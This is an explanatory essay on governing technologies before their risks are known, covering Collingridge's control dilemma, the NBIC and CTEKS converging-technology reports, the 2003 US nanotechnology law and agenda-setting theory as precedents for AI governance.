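# Governing technologies before their risks are known: precedents for AI from nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology

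## Converging technologies and the problem of governing them early

Converging technologies are fields of research that scientists and governments expect to merge and strengthen one another. The usual four are nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre), biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (the study of how minds work). A brain implant for a paralysed patient, for example, draws on all four. The electrodes have to be tiny, living tissue has to tolerate them, software has to decode the signals, and someone has to know enough about the brain to say where the electrodes go. Progress in any of these fields makes the implant better. An American report of 2002 named the group NBIC, for nano, bio, info and cogno, and a European Commission expert group responded in 2004 with its own alternative, CTEKS ("Converging Technologies for the European Knowledge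 Society").

Much of what the two reports described did not exist yet. Governments had to decide, with very little evidence about its effects, how much to spend on it, whom to consult and what, if anything, to restrict. They had been in a similar position with gene splicing in the 1970s, and they are again with artificial intelligence.

A government has to notice a technology before it can decide anything about it. Agenda setting is the process by which some problems and solutions get decision-makers' attention and others do not. Sound science does not guarantee that attention. Scientists have understood the basic mechanism of greenhouse warming for more than a century, but it reached the policy agenda only some two or three decades after they had confirmed that the effect could be large, as the environmental lawyer Edward Parson recounts in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016).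 Ozone depletion, by contrast, became a policy matter soon after the chemists Molina and Rowland described in 1974 how chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could cause it.

Technology assessment (TA) is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, done to inform decisions about it. In an early example from the 1960s, analysts in the United States studied how supersonic airliners would affect society, years before any airline carried passengers in one.

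The main episodes, in order:

- **1972:** The US Congress creates the Office of Technology Assessment.
- **1975:** Biologists meet at Asilomar, California, to discuss the safety of gene splicing.
- **1980:** David Collingridge publishes *The Social Control of Technology*.
- **1990:** The Human Genome Project begins, with money set aside for research on its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI research).
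- **1995:** Congress closes the Office of Technology Assessment.
- **2000:** The computer scientist Bill Joy publishes "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*.
- **2002:** The NBIC report appears.
- **2003:** Congress passes a law on nanotechnology research.
- **2004:** The CTEKS report appears.
- **2014:** The US government pauses funding for experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous.
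- **2023:** An open letter calls for a pause in large AI experiments; Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- **2024:** The European Union adopts its AI Act.
- **2026:** India hosts the AI Impact Summit.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the timing problem its best-known form, the control dilemma. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that the effects are coming and still be able to change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold together, because at the start people can change the technology but do not know what to change, and by the time they know, in his words, "control has become costly and slow".

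Collingridge illustrated the problem with the car, an example that Croy (1996) takes up in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a manufacturer or a government could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the dependence on oil. Today those effects are well known, but changing them is slow and expensive.

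Knowledge is scarce early on partly because the technology is still changing and partly because its effects depend on how people use it. Those effects only show once firms have sold products in large numbers and customers have changed their habits around them. Collingridge held that early decisions about technology are choices under ignorance, where some of the possible outcomes are unknown. Decision theorists often treat uncertain choices as choices under risk, where one can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the probability of harm from leaded petrol, because it was not yet on sale.

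Control gets harder for a different reason, which Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the first one, so changing it means changing them as well. With the car, these would include roads, filling stations and suburbs. Workers, owners and customers who rely on the technology also gain a reason to resist change, and they usually have more political weight than they did when the industry was small.

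Collingridge concentrated on keeping control cheap because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised preferring *corrigible* decisions, those where people would find a mistake quickly and cheaply and the damage would be small and easy to undo. This means keeping several technical options alive, watching for error after the decision as well as before it, and choosing the option with low fixed costs when nobody can estimate the cost of correction. A power system of many small plants is more corrigible than one of a few giant ones, but its electricity may be more expensive. Collingridge accepted that flexibility usually has a high price.

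### Objections, and what later users leave out

Croy's main objection is to the cost of corrigibility. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either, so a car maker could not have known how much to spend on corrigibility. Mistakes are certain to happen, but they may be trivial, and a developer who spends heavily to guard against trivial mistakes wastes money. When a problem is urgent, as in Croy's example of the search for an AIDS cure, the less flexible option may be the reasonable one. He concludes that some ability to predict is indispensable, and that developers should pursue some corrigible options but not insist that every option be corrigible.

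Collingridge's partial reply was that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system alone, without knowing how it will fare in the world. There is some truth in this. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he used, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. An engineer can identify all of these in a design before anyone knows its social effects. They help to rank two designs by how hard each would be to correct, but not to decide how much extra to pay for the better-ranked one, so Croy's objection still holds in a narrower form.

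Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, criticize how Collingridge frames the dilemma. It rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and who has power, but he never says precisely when "early" ends and "late" begins. He also treats control as something that politicians and other outsiders apply to a technology. If researchers can steer a project from within, by questioning its purposes as they set them, there may be more room for early influence than he allowed. Liebert and Schmidt add that applying his criteria strictly might stop new technologies from being developed at all.

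Collingridge is a standard reference in the literature on "responsible research and innovation", a movement that asks scientists and funders to consider the consequences of their work from the start. Genus and Stirling find that most of this literature cites his dilemma but makes little use of his proposals for resolving it. One neglected idea is the hedging circle. For example, electricity planners expect demand to grow and build extra capacity as a precaution. Consumers then use more because supply is ample, which seems to prove the planners right, and smaller or more efficient systems never get a fair comparison.

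The larger omission is Collingridge's political argument. He thought error was unavoidable, so he wanted decisions taken in small steps, with the people affected able to object and force a reversal. He was especially wary of experts whose work serves the large organisations that commission it. He cited the case of a leading authority who dominated research on lead in the 1930s and whose findings fixed a "safe" exposure limit that was wrong. A reader who takes only the dilemma from Collingridge is likely to conclude that governments need earlier and better expert advice, which is quite different from what he recommended. Genus and Stirling also criticise him for never explaining how to identify the people affected or give them real influence, and they argue that small steps fit badly with problems such as climate change that seem to call for large and rapid ones.

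### The dilemma in practice

Parson points out that societies have often controlled technological risks, although the dilemma, taken literally, implies that they cannot. He separates *knowledge conditions* (whether people understand the risk well enough to choose a response) from *control conditions* (whether they have the legal, political and technical means to carry it out) and asks how each varied across several decades of mostly environmental and safety risks.

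| Kind of risk | Knowledge | Control | Examples | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar mechanism of harm | Good | Ordinary regulation, often late | Car exhaust, once its chemistry was understood | Easier |
| Complex system with rare, severe failures | Weak | Strong: few operators, layered safeguards | Nuclear power, civil aviation | Easier |
| Research that might itself cause catastrophe | Very weak | Strong: public funders, small expert communities | Early gene splicing, particle colliders | Easier |
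| Newly discovered mechanism of harm | Weak at first | Weak: the product is already in wide use | CFCs, smog when first explained | Harder |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Weak until use spreads | Weak: millions of users to govern | Smartphones, genetic enhancement | Harder |
| Loosely bounded field under a single name | Weak: one label, many different risks | Weak: rules miss their target or are easy to evade | AI, nanotechnology, synthetic biology | Harder |

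A new technology is not always hard to govern, because new machines still emit old pollutants whose behavior chemists understand. Strong enough control can also make up for weak knowledge. Parson's boldest example is nuclear power. He cites estimates of roughly 35 deaths soon after the 1986 Chernobyl accident and about 4,000 later deaths from cancer, compared with 13,200 deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States in 2010 alone.

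Parson is cautious about trusting this record. A few decades may be too short to judge a system whose worst failures are very rare, and humanity may simply have been lucky with the research risks. Even late regulation of familiar pollutants counts as a success only where nature can recover in the meantime. Converging technologies fall mostly in the bottom two rows, and Parson expects more such cases from synthetic biology, neuroscience and AI, which all draw on advances in information technology and nanotechnology.

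Parson's proposals for easing the tension address both conditions. He argues that risk assessors should take disciplined speculation seriously, including about how people might want to use a new capability, without waiting for the level of proof a scientific journal would require. Governments should be more willing to impose controls early, including on research if necessary, and should design controls that they can tighten or loosen later. He would also give more of these decisions to technically competent agencies, which he admits takes power away from elected bodies. Collingridge agreed that decisions should be revisable, but he saw reliance on experts as one way a society loses the ability to correct itself.

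### A worked example of timing

In an example with invented numbers, a regulator can impose a rule on a new technology now, at a cost of 10, and fully prevent a certain harm. If the regulator waits and the harm appears, correcting it will cost 100. If the harm never appears, waiting costs nothing. If the probability of harm is p, waiting costs 100 × p on average, while the rule costs 10 either way. The early rule therefore costs less on average than waiting only if p is above 10%.

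Suppose experts first put p at 5%. The expected cost of waiting is then 5, less than the rule's cost of 10, so the regulator should wait. If an assessment raises the estimate to 20%, the expected cost of waiting rises to 20, and the rule becomes the better choice by 10. The assessment changes the decision even though the technology is the same. Had it raised the estimate only to 8%, the regulator should still have waited, because the expected cost of waiting would have remained below 10.

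A regulator can also estimate the study's value before knowing its result. Suppose the study has a one-in-four chance of putting the probability of harm at 20% and otherwise rules the harm out, which averages to the original 5%. With the study, the regulator pays for the rule a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, for an expected cost of 2.5. Without it, the expected cost is 5, so the study is worth up to 2.5.

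Now suppose the rule is reversible. If the technology proves harmless, the regulator repeals the rule early, at a cost of only 4. If it proves harmful, the rule stays and costs the full 10. The expected cost of acting is then 10 × p + 4 × (1 − p), or 4 + 6p, which is below 100p whenever p exceeds about 4.3%. At the original estimate of 5%, the regulator should therefore act without a study. This is a simple example of Collingridge's case for corrigibility, applied to the rule instead of the technology.

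The threshold depends just as much on the other assumptions. It doubles to 20% if the rule prevents the harm only half the time, and drops to 1% if late correction costs 1,000 instead of 100. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives a reason to take the higher cost seriously for AI that runs critical infrastructure. A failure can spread from one system to the next, so the cost of delay can grow multiplicatively while the cost of early safeguards grows only additively. Collingridge would have objected to this calculation because it needs a value for p, and Croy would add that the 10 and the 100 are also guesses.

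Another problem with the reversible rule is that it assumes evidence of harmlessness will emerge while the rule is in force. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting, where evidence arrives with time alone, from learning by doing, where people find out about a technology only by scaling it up. A ban prevents learning by doing. They propose an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far a firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. In their model, scaling up is irreversible, and the firm may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. They prove that the right speed limit gives society the best worst-case outcome. They do not settle where to set the limit in practice or how to enforce it.

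### Why AI raises the same problem

With AI, both halves of the dilemma arise quickly. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act on thin evidence may lock in ineffective measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society open to serious harm. The best systems improve markedly from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. Developers also know a good deal about their models that they do not publish. AI is already becoming entrenched, since applications in healthcare, finance and other sectors rely on a small number of models. Early rules can also become outdated. Some apply only above a set amount of computing power used in training, but developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers. One reason to wait is peculiar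 to AI, namely that stronger models may make safety research more productive. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of when to stop and learn, finds that postponing the research is worthwhile only if this happens and if earlier findings would have become obsolete as the AI models advanced. Even then, the danger during the delay can outweigh the gain.

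## How vision reports put converging technologies on the agenda

Before regulators could weigh early action against delay for converging technologies, someone had to define these technologies as a single subject. In 2001 nanotechnologists, geneticists, computer scientists and psychologists had separate journals and budgets, and few of them thought they were working in the same field. Two expert reports, one American and one European, named that field and described what it could become.

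A funder can more easily open a budget line for "nanotechnology" than for unnamed work between chemistry and neuroscience, and once it does, scientists will describe their work as nanotechnology. The European report *Converging Technologies* (Nordmann, 2004) observes that funding is a major reason for researchers to call themselves nanoscale researchers, and that creative relabelling can always produce figures for publications and patents. Officials may then read those figures as proof that the field is growing. A vision of what the field will do gives a government another reason to fund it. It also worries other governments, which start their own programmes so as not to fall behind, and the first government can cite those programmes when it renews its funding.

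### The American report

In December 2001 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Commerce held a two-day workshop on technologies for improving human performance, at the request of the subcommittee that coordinates federal nanotechnology research. Two NSF officials edited the results: Mihail Roco, its senior adviser on nanotechnology and a main architect of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (the federal research programme), and William Bainbridge, a sociologist. They added papers that arrived after the meeting and published about 70 contributions in June 2002 as *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, the NBIC report.

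The core argument starts from the fact that living and non-living things consist of the same atoms, which combine by the same principles. Scientists were learning to observe and build things at that scale, so Roco and Bainbridge concluded that people would be able to understand and, where desirable, control systems as different as neurons, computer components, human metabolism and vehicles. They expected the sciences to reunite on this basis in a "new renaissance".

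*Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002) predicted that within ten to twenty years, fast links between brains and machines would change factory work, control cars, secure military superiority and make new sports and art forms possible. It also predicted that control over the genetics of people, animals and crops would greatly improve human welfare in that time. One passage imagines an extra sense called GULP (for "Giant UpLoad Process"), with which a person could swallow a book whole and have its contents ready for use in reasoning. The report acknowledges that work on new sense organs had barely begun, though implants for the ear and the retina looked promising. By 2022, paralysed volunteers had moved cursors and robotic arms through brain implants, but nobody was using such implants to run factories or drive cars.

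Roco and Bainbridge recommended that scientists, social scientists and civic organisations address the ethical, legal and economic implications from the beginning. Elsewhere they were more relaxed, predicting that on genetic control "widespread consensus about ethical, legal, and moral issues will be built in the process" and suggesting that wholly new ethical principles might come to govern such things as brain implants and the role of robots. The prediction about genetic control gives governments no procedure to follow if consensus fails to appear, and people still disagree sharply about altering human genes.

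Cognitive science, the C in NBIC, fits the argument from atoms least well. In *Converging Technologies and their impact on the Social Sciences and Humanities*, the final report of the CONTECS research project, Andler, Barthelmé and colleagues (2008) point out that very few cognitive scientists study anything at the nanoscale. Many think that the mind has to be explained at several levels, and that the lower levels are mostly irrelevant to the higher ones. Knowing which molecules take part in memory, for example, does not explain why people forget names more easily than faces. Andler and colleagues also found that the promoters of NBIC took cognitive science to mean brain science plus artificial intelligence and left out psychology, which is an odd omission for a programme about human performance.

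### The European reply

The European Commission's foresight unit reported on the American conferences in a June 2003 newsletter and announced that the Commission planned its own expert group. The group formed that December with 25 members, including a neurobiologist, a peace researcher, a futurologist, several economists and philosophers, and the director of a Dutch technology assessment institute. Kristine Bruland, a historian in Oslo, chaired it. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher in Darmstadt, was its rapporteur and prepared the text. The members met formally four times between February and June 2004 and delivered their report in July.

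The group's mandate was to explore the potential and risks of converging technologies, identify where they might be useful, and relate them to European policy goals, chiefly the Lisbon strategy, the EU's plan to become a competitive knowledge economy. The terms of reference mention repeated criticism of the American report's sweeping technical assumptions and list realism among ten guiding principles. They also made it a priority to clarify the civil benefits of the research so as to give it "a new legitimacy". The group was thus asked to make the research acceptable as well as to examine it, and the opening paragraph of its report called for investment.

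The group defined converging technologies as technologies and bodies of knowledge that enable one another in pursuit of a common goal. Most of the report follows from including a goal in the definition. The Americans had chosen "improving human performance" as their goal. In a Canadian foresight study, the goals were health, food and ecosystems. A Norwegian researcher proposed waters in which salmon thrive, a goal to which genomics, environmental science and economics would contribute. Nordmann argued that because somebody always has to choose the goal, converging technologies "always involve an element of agenda-setting", and that Europe should set its agenda deliberately and in public.

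CTEKS therefore has no single goal. The group expected many programmes, each with its own goal, and suggested starting with the treatment of obesity, natural language processing (getting computers to handle ordinary language) and "intelligent dwelling". To find areas that would stay worthwhile whatever happened, the members wrote four scenarios for Europe in 2020. The scenarios differed on whether public resistance to technology would matter, whether Europe would cherish its cultural diversity or try to overcome it, and whether it would put growth above social and environmental justice. Research on health, education and infrastructure kept general public support across the scenarios. Research on the environment and energy also remained of major interest, but in some scenarios people fought over it.

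Agenda-setting can be read as a way around Collingridge's control dilemma. If a field does not exist until somebody sets its goal, choosing the goal lets people control the field before anyone knows its effects. But the component technologies have many uses, so the goal binds only the people who accept the funding attached to it. Nordmann conceded that agenda-setting does not protect against military uses of civilian results, unintended consequences, or harmful products from private companies and other countries.

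It also leaves funders with little basis for deciding what to support. A research agency normally looks first at where its scientists are strong, but CTEKS would have no scientists until the money arrived. The group proposed judging each programme against benchmarks that its organisers would set along with the goal, and comparing the cost of every technical solution with that of low-tech or no-tech alternatives such as legislation or voluntary action. The second test is stricter because it allows for the possibility that the best choice is to fund no programme.

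### How the European proposals were to work

The first of the group's 16 recommendations was to create a research community through a programme called "Widening the Circles of Convergence" (WiCC). A small office would invite selected researchers to workshops, where they would propose goals in an area such as health or energy and draw up invitation lists for larger conferences. At the end of each conference, participants would draft trial calls for funding and look for partners. Social scientists, ethicists, companies and public bodies would also take part. The group thought this could make CTEKS a European research priority in its own right within three to five years.

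A second process, EuroSpecs, was to write social norms into design specifications. With obesity, for example, officials would start from the need and list the norms any solution must respect, perhaps that people who do not want a device can live comfortably without it. Researchers in universities and companies would then submit designs, as architects do in a competition. The organisers would prepare a road map for the best entries, with costs, obstacles and a timetable. They would then compare these entries with political and regulatory ways of reaching the same end, and with leaving the matter to the market. The funder would invite bids only after a range of people, from scientists to ethicists and campaign groups, had approved a design.

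The group listed some norms for debate. Systems too small to see should still be detectable, and developers should supply tools for finding them and screening them off. Basic techniques for building molecular structures should belong to everyone. Europe should pursue engineering *for* the mind, which improves how people find and use information, but not engineering *of* the mind, which alters the brain itself.

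Nordmann supported this last preference with a short piece of science fiction. Brain implants that give access to expert knowledge go on sale after successful animal tests. About 5% of them never work, and another 5% of users lose access within three months. Half of the remaining users have to stop and concentrate to retrieve anything, and a few people go mad. The implants fail because a voice-operated wristband that provides the same services has been on sale for years. Voice-operated watches did go on sale about a decade later, but the story is useful because it exposes an assumption shared by enthusiasts and critics of enhancement, that everyone will want or need an implant if it confers an advantage.

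Social research was to run alongside the laboratory work, an arrangement called *Begleitforschung* ("accompanying research") in German and similar to real-time technology assessment. Social scientists would join research teams as participants and observers. They were to identify the points at which a project could still change direction and tell the funders about them in time.

The group also wanted an observatory, a standing committee that would monitor research on converging technologies worldwide, study its social effects and host public debate. Its core members were to be social scientists and philosophers who also took part in WiCC and EuroSpecs. They would have known the science well, unlike most outside critics, but they would have been assessing a programme they were helping to run. This raises Collingridge's worry about experts who serve the organisations that commission their work,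 and the group did not say how it would deal with that.

The eleventh recommendation was to maintain "a strict line" between military ambitions and European research, with an exception for research on detecting biological weapons and cyberattacks. Jürgen Altmann, the peace researcher in the group, contributed a paper on military nanotechnology, and the report gives examples of possible weapons. Particles that carry a drug into the brain could carry an incapacitating agent instead. A treatment that acts only on cells with a certain DNA pattern could become a weapon against people with a certain genetic trait. The members feared an arms race in which states could not negotiate limits because no one knew what the other side's weapons could do. They also recommended preventive limits on military robots.

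### What the reports achieved

The European Commission funded CONTECS from 2006 to 2008 to develop a research agenda for the social sciences. Its members read the policy documents, held two expert workshops and interviewed researchers and central figures in the debate. They concluded that NBIC had never been a major official programme of the United States and was used mainly to argue for more spending on nanotechnology. The NSF regularly mentioned converging technologies in its budget requests from 2003, but funds specifically for them were fairly small and mostly stayed within the nanotechnology initiative. Nanotechnology itself received much more support, and Congress passed a law specifically for it in 2003.

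The CONTECS researchers guessed that NBIC may have been an attempt to repeat the success of the nanotechnology initiative by promising results in health and the environment. American sciences compete for federal money, and the life sciences had often won at the expense of the physical sciences until the nanotechnology initiative changed that. The researchers' interviews in the United States left them with the impression that the initiative was looking for its own "man to the moon" project.

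Europeans often took NBIC for a US national strategy, while the Americans interviewed by the project did not take its grander visions at face value. If this is right, Europe was partly responding to a programme that scarcely existed. The vision still put converging technologies on the agenda, because other governments only had to believe that the US government was serious.

Many scientists working in the overlap between nanotechnology, biology and computing had never heard of the label NBIC, and some admitted that they repeated the hype only to get grants. The label had not led companies to invest. The CONTECS researchers extracted more than 100 research fields from the policy documents, grouped them into eight areas, and compared the promises in each with the state of the art. The gap was widest in brain enhancement, physical enhancement and synthetic biology (the design of new biological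 parts and organisms). The researchers expected applications before long in most of the other areas, including sensors and pattern recognition, and they were right about pattern recognition.

Andler and colleagues did not regard the interviews as sufficient proof that the idea of convergence has no influence on scientists. Daniel Andler, a philosopher and the first author, had also been a member of the group that wrote the CTEKS report, so the comparison between the American and European approaches was not neutral. The finding about American budgets is the safest because the project could check it against public documents.

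The European report also had mixed results. The group called the establishment of CTEKS as a thematic priority its first and most important recommendation, but the EU did not follow it. Converging technologies was not among the ten themes of the EU's next research programme, which ran from 2007 to 2013. The second recommendation, to bring the subject into existing programmes, had more success. CONTECS found that the EU had made "converging sciences and technologies" a central concept in its funding for nanotechnology. The Commission also paid for social research on convergence, including CONTECS itself. In 2008 the Commission recommended a code of conduct for nanotechnology research, but this owed little to the group, since the Commission had already raised the idea in its own nanotechnology strategy. The report also took a strict line against military aims, but the EU has funded military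 research through the European Defence Fund since 2021.

WiCC, EuroSpecs and the permanent observatory seem to have left little trace. In a short history of the term, the OECD's *Challenges and Opportunities for Innovation through Technology* (2014) credits the CTEKS group with extending convergence to all sciences and developing an approach to governance, but mentions none of the three.

### Was the label useful?

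The OECD approved its report in October 2013, more than a decade after the NBIC workshop. By then its staff saw a distinction emerging between "converging technologies" and "technology convergence". Policymakers use the first term when they discuss priorities, to label groups of fields that might benefit one another. The second refers to actual cases, such as the joining of electronics and photonics (the use of light to carry signals) in Japanese work on advanced chips. A companion report on nanotechnology, OECD (2014), approved that December, discusses both terms in its first chapter.

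The OECD judged that the label "converging technologies" helps governments set priorities, but that too much emphasis on it may inhibit convergence in research and product development. One plausible reason is that convergence takes several forms. Specialists may work side by side or merge their methods into a new discipline. Each form needs its own kind of coordination, but officials who think in terms of a single label are likely to design a single policy. Few governments outside North America and Europe used the term. The exception was Israel, which began a programme with a budget of 120 to 130 million dollars for 2007 to 2012, but used the term simply to mean a way for disciplines to work together.

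The OECD also wanted public debate to focus less on speculative human enhancement and more on concrete cases in areas such as health, energy and transport. Nordmann himself later criticised the focus on speculation. Nanotechnology had suffered from a similar distraction. Andrew Maynard, a scientist who has long worked on its risks, reports the complaint that years were lost to arguing over how to define it. A worker who breathes in carbon nanotubes faces the same hazard under any definition, although regulators do need one to know which products a rule covers.

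Roco's own proposals for governance depend only partly on the label "converging technologies". By 2008 he had proposed that governments support the new technologies, develop them responsibly with attention to health, safety and ethics, build partnerships at home and abroad, and plan for the long term. He wanted them to begin by adapting existing rules and agencies, and to create new ones specifically for converging technologies where adaptation was not enough. He also wanted them to build expertise into national institutions and make international agreements, with a consultative group from many countries to coordinate the work. He favoured voluntary, science-based measures for managing risk.

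This plan is more workable than the NBIC report's forecast of consensus. A drug regulator can adapt its rules to nanoscale medicines without waiting for anyone to define convergence, and the plan allows for more binding rules if adaptation fails. Its weak point is who would carry it out, since Roco was promoting the same technologies he proposed to govern. The CONTECS researchers thought that American research into the ethical and social aspects of NBIC largely reflected the personal inclinations of a few people inside the funding agencies. In 2003, for example, Bainbridge spoke at an award banquet of the World Transhumanist Association, a group that favours radical human enhancement.

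### Convergence today

In 2013 Roco and his co-workers reviewed a decade of joint work across the four fields. They judged that it had proved viable but that most of it had been "reactive", meaning that researchers had combined fields when an opportunity came up. This fits what CONTECS had found in 2008, that there was little sign of spectacular advances using all four fields together. Its members suggested watching combinations of two or three fields instead.

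Computing and biology have since converged. In 2020 AlphaFold, a specialised AI system from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurement. A protein's shape largely determines what it does in the body and which drugs can attach to it, and biologists had spent decades working out these shapes one at a time. In 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute published predictions for about 200 million proteins.

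Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, grew out of work on natural language processing, one of the three topics that the European group had suggested in 2004. The group imagined a public programme in which linguists, cognitive scientists, social scientists and engineers would agree on a goal and then design towards it. Instead, companies trained very large models on text, largely with private money, and found that the models could do a good deal more than process language. In 2022 researchers at Meta trained a similar model on protein sequences and used it to predict the shapes of more than 600 million proteins. Meta did not need a European research grant, so a process like EuroSpecs, which attaches conditions to public funds, would have had no power over the project.

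## How a new technology reaches lawmakers' agendas

The NBIC report came out in June 2002, and by December 2003 the United States had a law on nanotechnology. Legislation seldom follows an expert report so quickly. Lawmakers have time for only a small share of the subjects that experts, companies and campaigners bring to them, and a vision of the future gives them no particular reason to act soon.

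In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the American political scientist John Kingdon offered the best-known explanation of how a subject reaches lawmakers' agendas. In his multiple-streams account, problems, solutions and politics develop largely separately, and a subject reaches the agenda when someone joins them together. He doubted that officials usually notice a problem, look for solutions and then pick the best one.

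### Problems, solutions and politics

Many bad conditions never become political problems. A condition becomes one when people decide the government should do something about it. They may decide this because of statistics, complaints about an existing programme, or a *focusing event*, such as a plane crash, that suddenly draws attention to the condition.

Specialists in universities, government offices and interest groups work on proposals, often for years before anyone in power asks for them. Schiff (2023) explains in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* that these proposals must be technically feasible, affordable and have "value acceptability", meaning that they fit the values of the people who would have to approve them. Political conditions change on a separate timetable, through elections, changes of government, lobbying and shifts in the national mood.

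A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, political will and an available solution coincide. Some windows open on schedule, such as when a programme's funding comes up for renewal, and others open after an accident or a surprising election. Kingdon called the people who use these windows policy entrepreneurs. They usually have a solution ready and look for a problem to attach it to. In one of his examples, advocates of urban public transport offered it at different times as an answer to congestion, air pollution and energy shortages.

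The account is easy to apply after the fact, since any law that passes must have had a problem behind it, a text and enough votes. It is more informative to ask whether these three elements developed separately, who brought them together, and what was dropped in the process.

### The nanotechnology law of 2003

President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act (2003), Public Law 108-153, on 3 December 2003. The Act adopted an existing programme, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which the Clinton administration had set up in 2000. Federal spending on nanotechnology had grown from $116 million in 1997 to $770 million in 2003, but no statute had specifically authorised the programme. According to the original Senate bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2003), funding would therefore be "tentative and subject to instability".

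Supporters of American government spending on nanotechnology presented it as a solution to the problem of foreign competition. According to *Contradictory intent?* (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006), Mihail Roco, the official who co-edited the NBIC report, reported that worldwide government spending had risen sevenfold since 1997 and that at least 30 countries had nanotechnology programmes or activities. By his own account, other countries had copied the American initiative, and their programmes were now a reason for more American spending. Alan Marty of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, told the House Science Committee that foreign competitors were ahead in several areas. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation, told the committee that failing to develop nanotechnology would "amount to unilateral disarmament".

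The rewards promised from nanotechnology were large and hard to check. The National Science Foundation had forecast an economic impact of over $1 trillion by 2015. The original bill gave a vaguer date, putting the American market at over $1 trillion "later this century". The inventor Ray Kurzweil told Congress that in the 2020s nanotechnology and related technologies would bring the chance to overcome pollution, poverty, disease and ageing.

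Nanotechnology also raised fears. In 2000 Bill Joy warned that self-replicating nanoscale robots might outcompete people for natural resources (the "grey goo" scenario), or that superior artificial intelligence might threaten human survival. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) brought this kind of disaster to a wide readership. In 2003 the ETC Group, a campaign organisation, suggested that nanotechnology might be the next asbestos, and Prince Charles called for caution.

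Officials also worried that public opposition could be bad for business. It had imposed huge costs on the American nuclear industry, and many people blamed it for disappointing profits from genetically modified crops. Six days after the signing, Philip Bond, an under-secretary at the Department of Commerce, said that the government had to identify legitimate ethical issues and address them quickly "as a business proposition".

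The bill faced little political opposition. Clinton had started the programme, and Bush had increased its funding faster. The Senate took up the bill without objection and passed it on 18 November, and the House passed it two days later.

Kingdon's account only partly fits this history. The streams were not very separate, because Roco helped to run the programme, supplied figures on foreign competition and promoted forecasts of its benefits. It is also hard to say what opened the window. No accident or election prompted the law, and funding had already risen every year since 1997, so this steady growth may explain the law just as well.

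The account better explains the law's provisions on society. The problem was worry about public resistance, and there was already a model in the Human Genome Project's research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). Because the bill was likely to pass, advocates had a chance to add provisions that Congress would probably never have enacted separately.

### What the law required

The Act required the programme to ensure that ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns "are considered during the development of nanotechnology". These included the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity".

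It required the programme to fund research on societal concerns and spread the results, and to include activities on the subject in its interdisciplinary research centres. The programme also had to integrate societal research with laboratory research "insofar as possible" and hold regular public discussions, such as citizens' panels and consensus conferences, "as appropriate". The blog Technopolis (2004) had heard that the Senate had cut the wording on citizens' panels. The final law included it, and the blog called it "something of a first in U.S. lawmaking".

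Integration was the most ambitious of these. In April 2003, the political theorist of technology Langdon Winner advised the House Science Committee against an ethics programme cut off from research and policy. He had in mind research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), which critics said had little power to influence policy. Fisher and Mahajan knew of no earlier federal programme that had built social research into technical work, and they thought integration could change how the government develops technology.

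However, the same list of activities includes "accelerating the deployment and application" of nanotechnology in the private sector. A company that waits for social research may reach the market later, and the law has no rule for such cases. It also doesn't specify who should consider the societal concerns or whether they may change anything as a result. Fisher and Mahajan accept that a cynic could read the provisions as an empty concession to calm the public, but they also see room for a serious effort.

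The Act's funding supports the cynical reading more than its wording does. The Act authorised about $3.68 billion for five agencies over four years, though Congress still had to provide the money each year. The Environmental Protection Agency's share was $24.8 million, or less than 1%. The House Science Committee voted down an amendment that would have reserved at least 5% of the programme's funds, or about $184 million of the full sum, for research on societal and ethical implications. The original Senate bill would have given a centre for such research $5 million a year. The final law created an "American Nanotechnology Preparedness Center" for similar work but set no amount for it.

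To oversee the programme, Congress required it to report each year what it spent on societal concerns, and required the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the programme every three years. The Council also had to study whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing, and whether the country needed standards or guidelines for matters such as self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. The agencies' spending authority under the law ended with the 2008 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, but many of the law's other provisions have no end date.

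### How federal officials framed AI

An issue frame is the aspect of an issue that someone emphasizes when presenting it, such as economic growth, ethics or international competition. The frame affects which solutions seem relevant and whose advice counts. If AI is framed mainly as an economic opportunity, for example, the obvious advisers are companies and the obvious policy is to train more engineers.

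Schiff examined the frames in 63 documents that the federal government published between 2016 and 2020 and listed on its AI website as key strategic documents. Across about 2,300 pages, he labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and frames in them.

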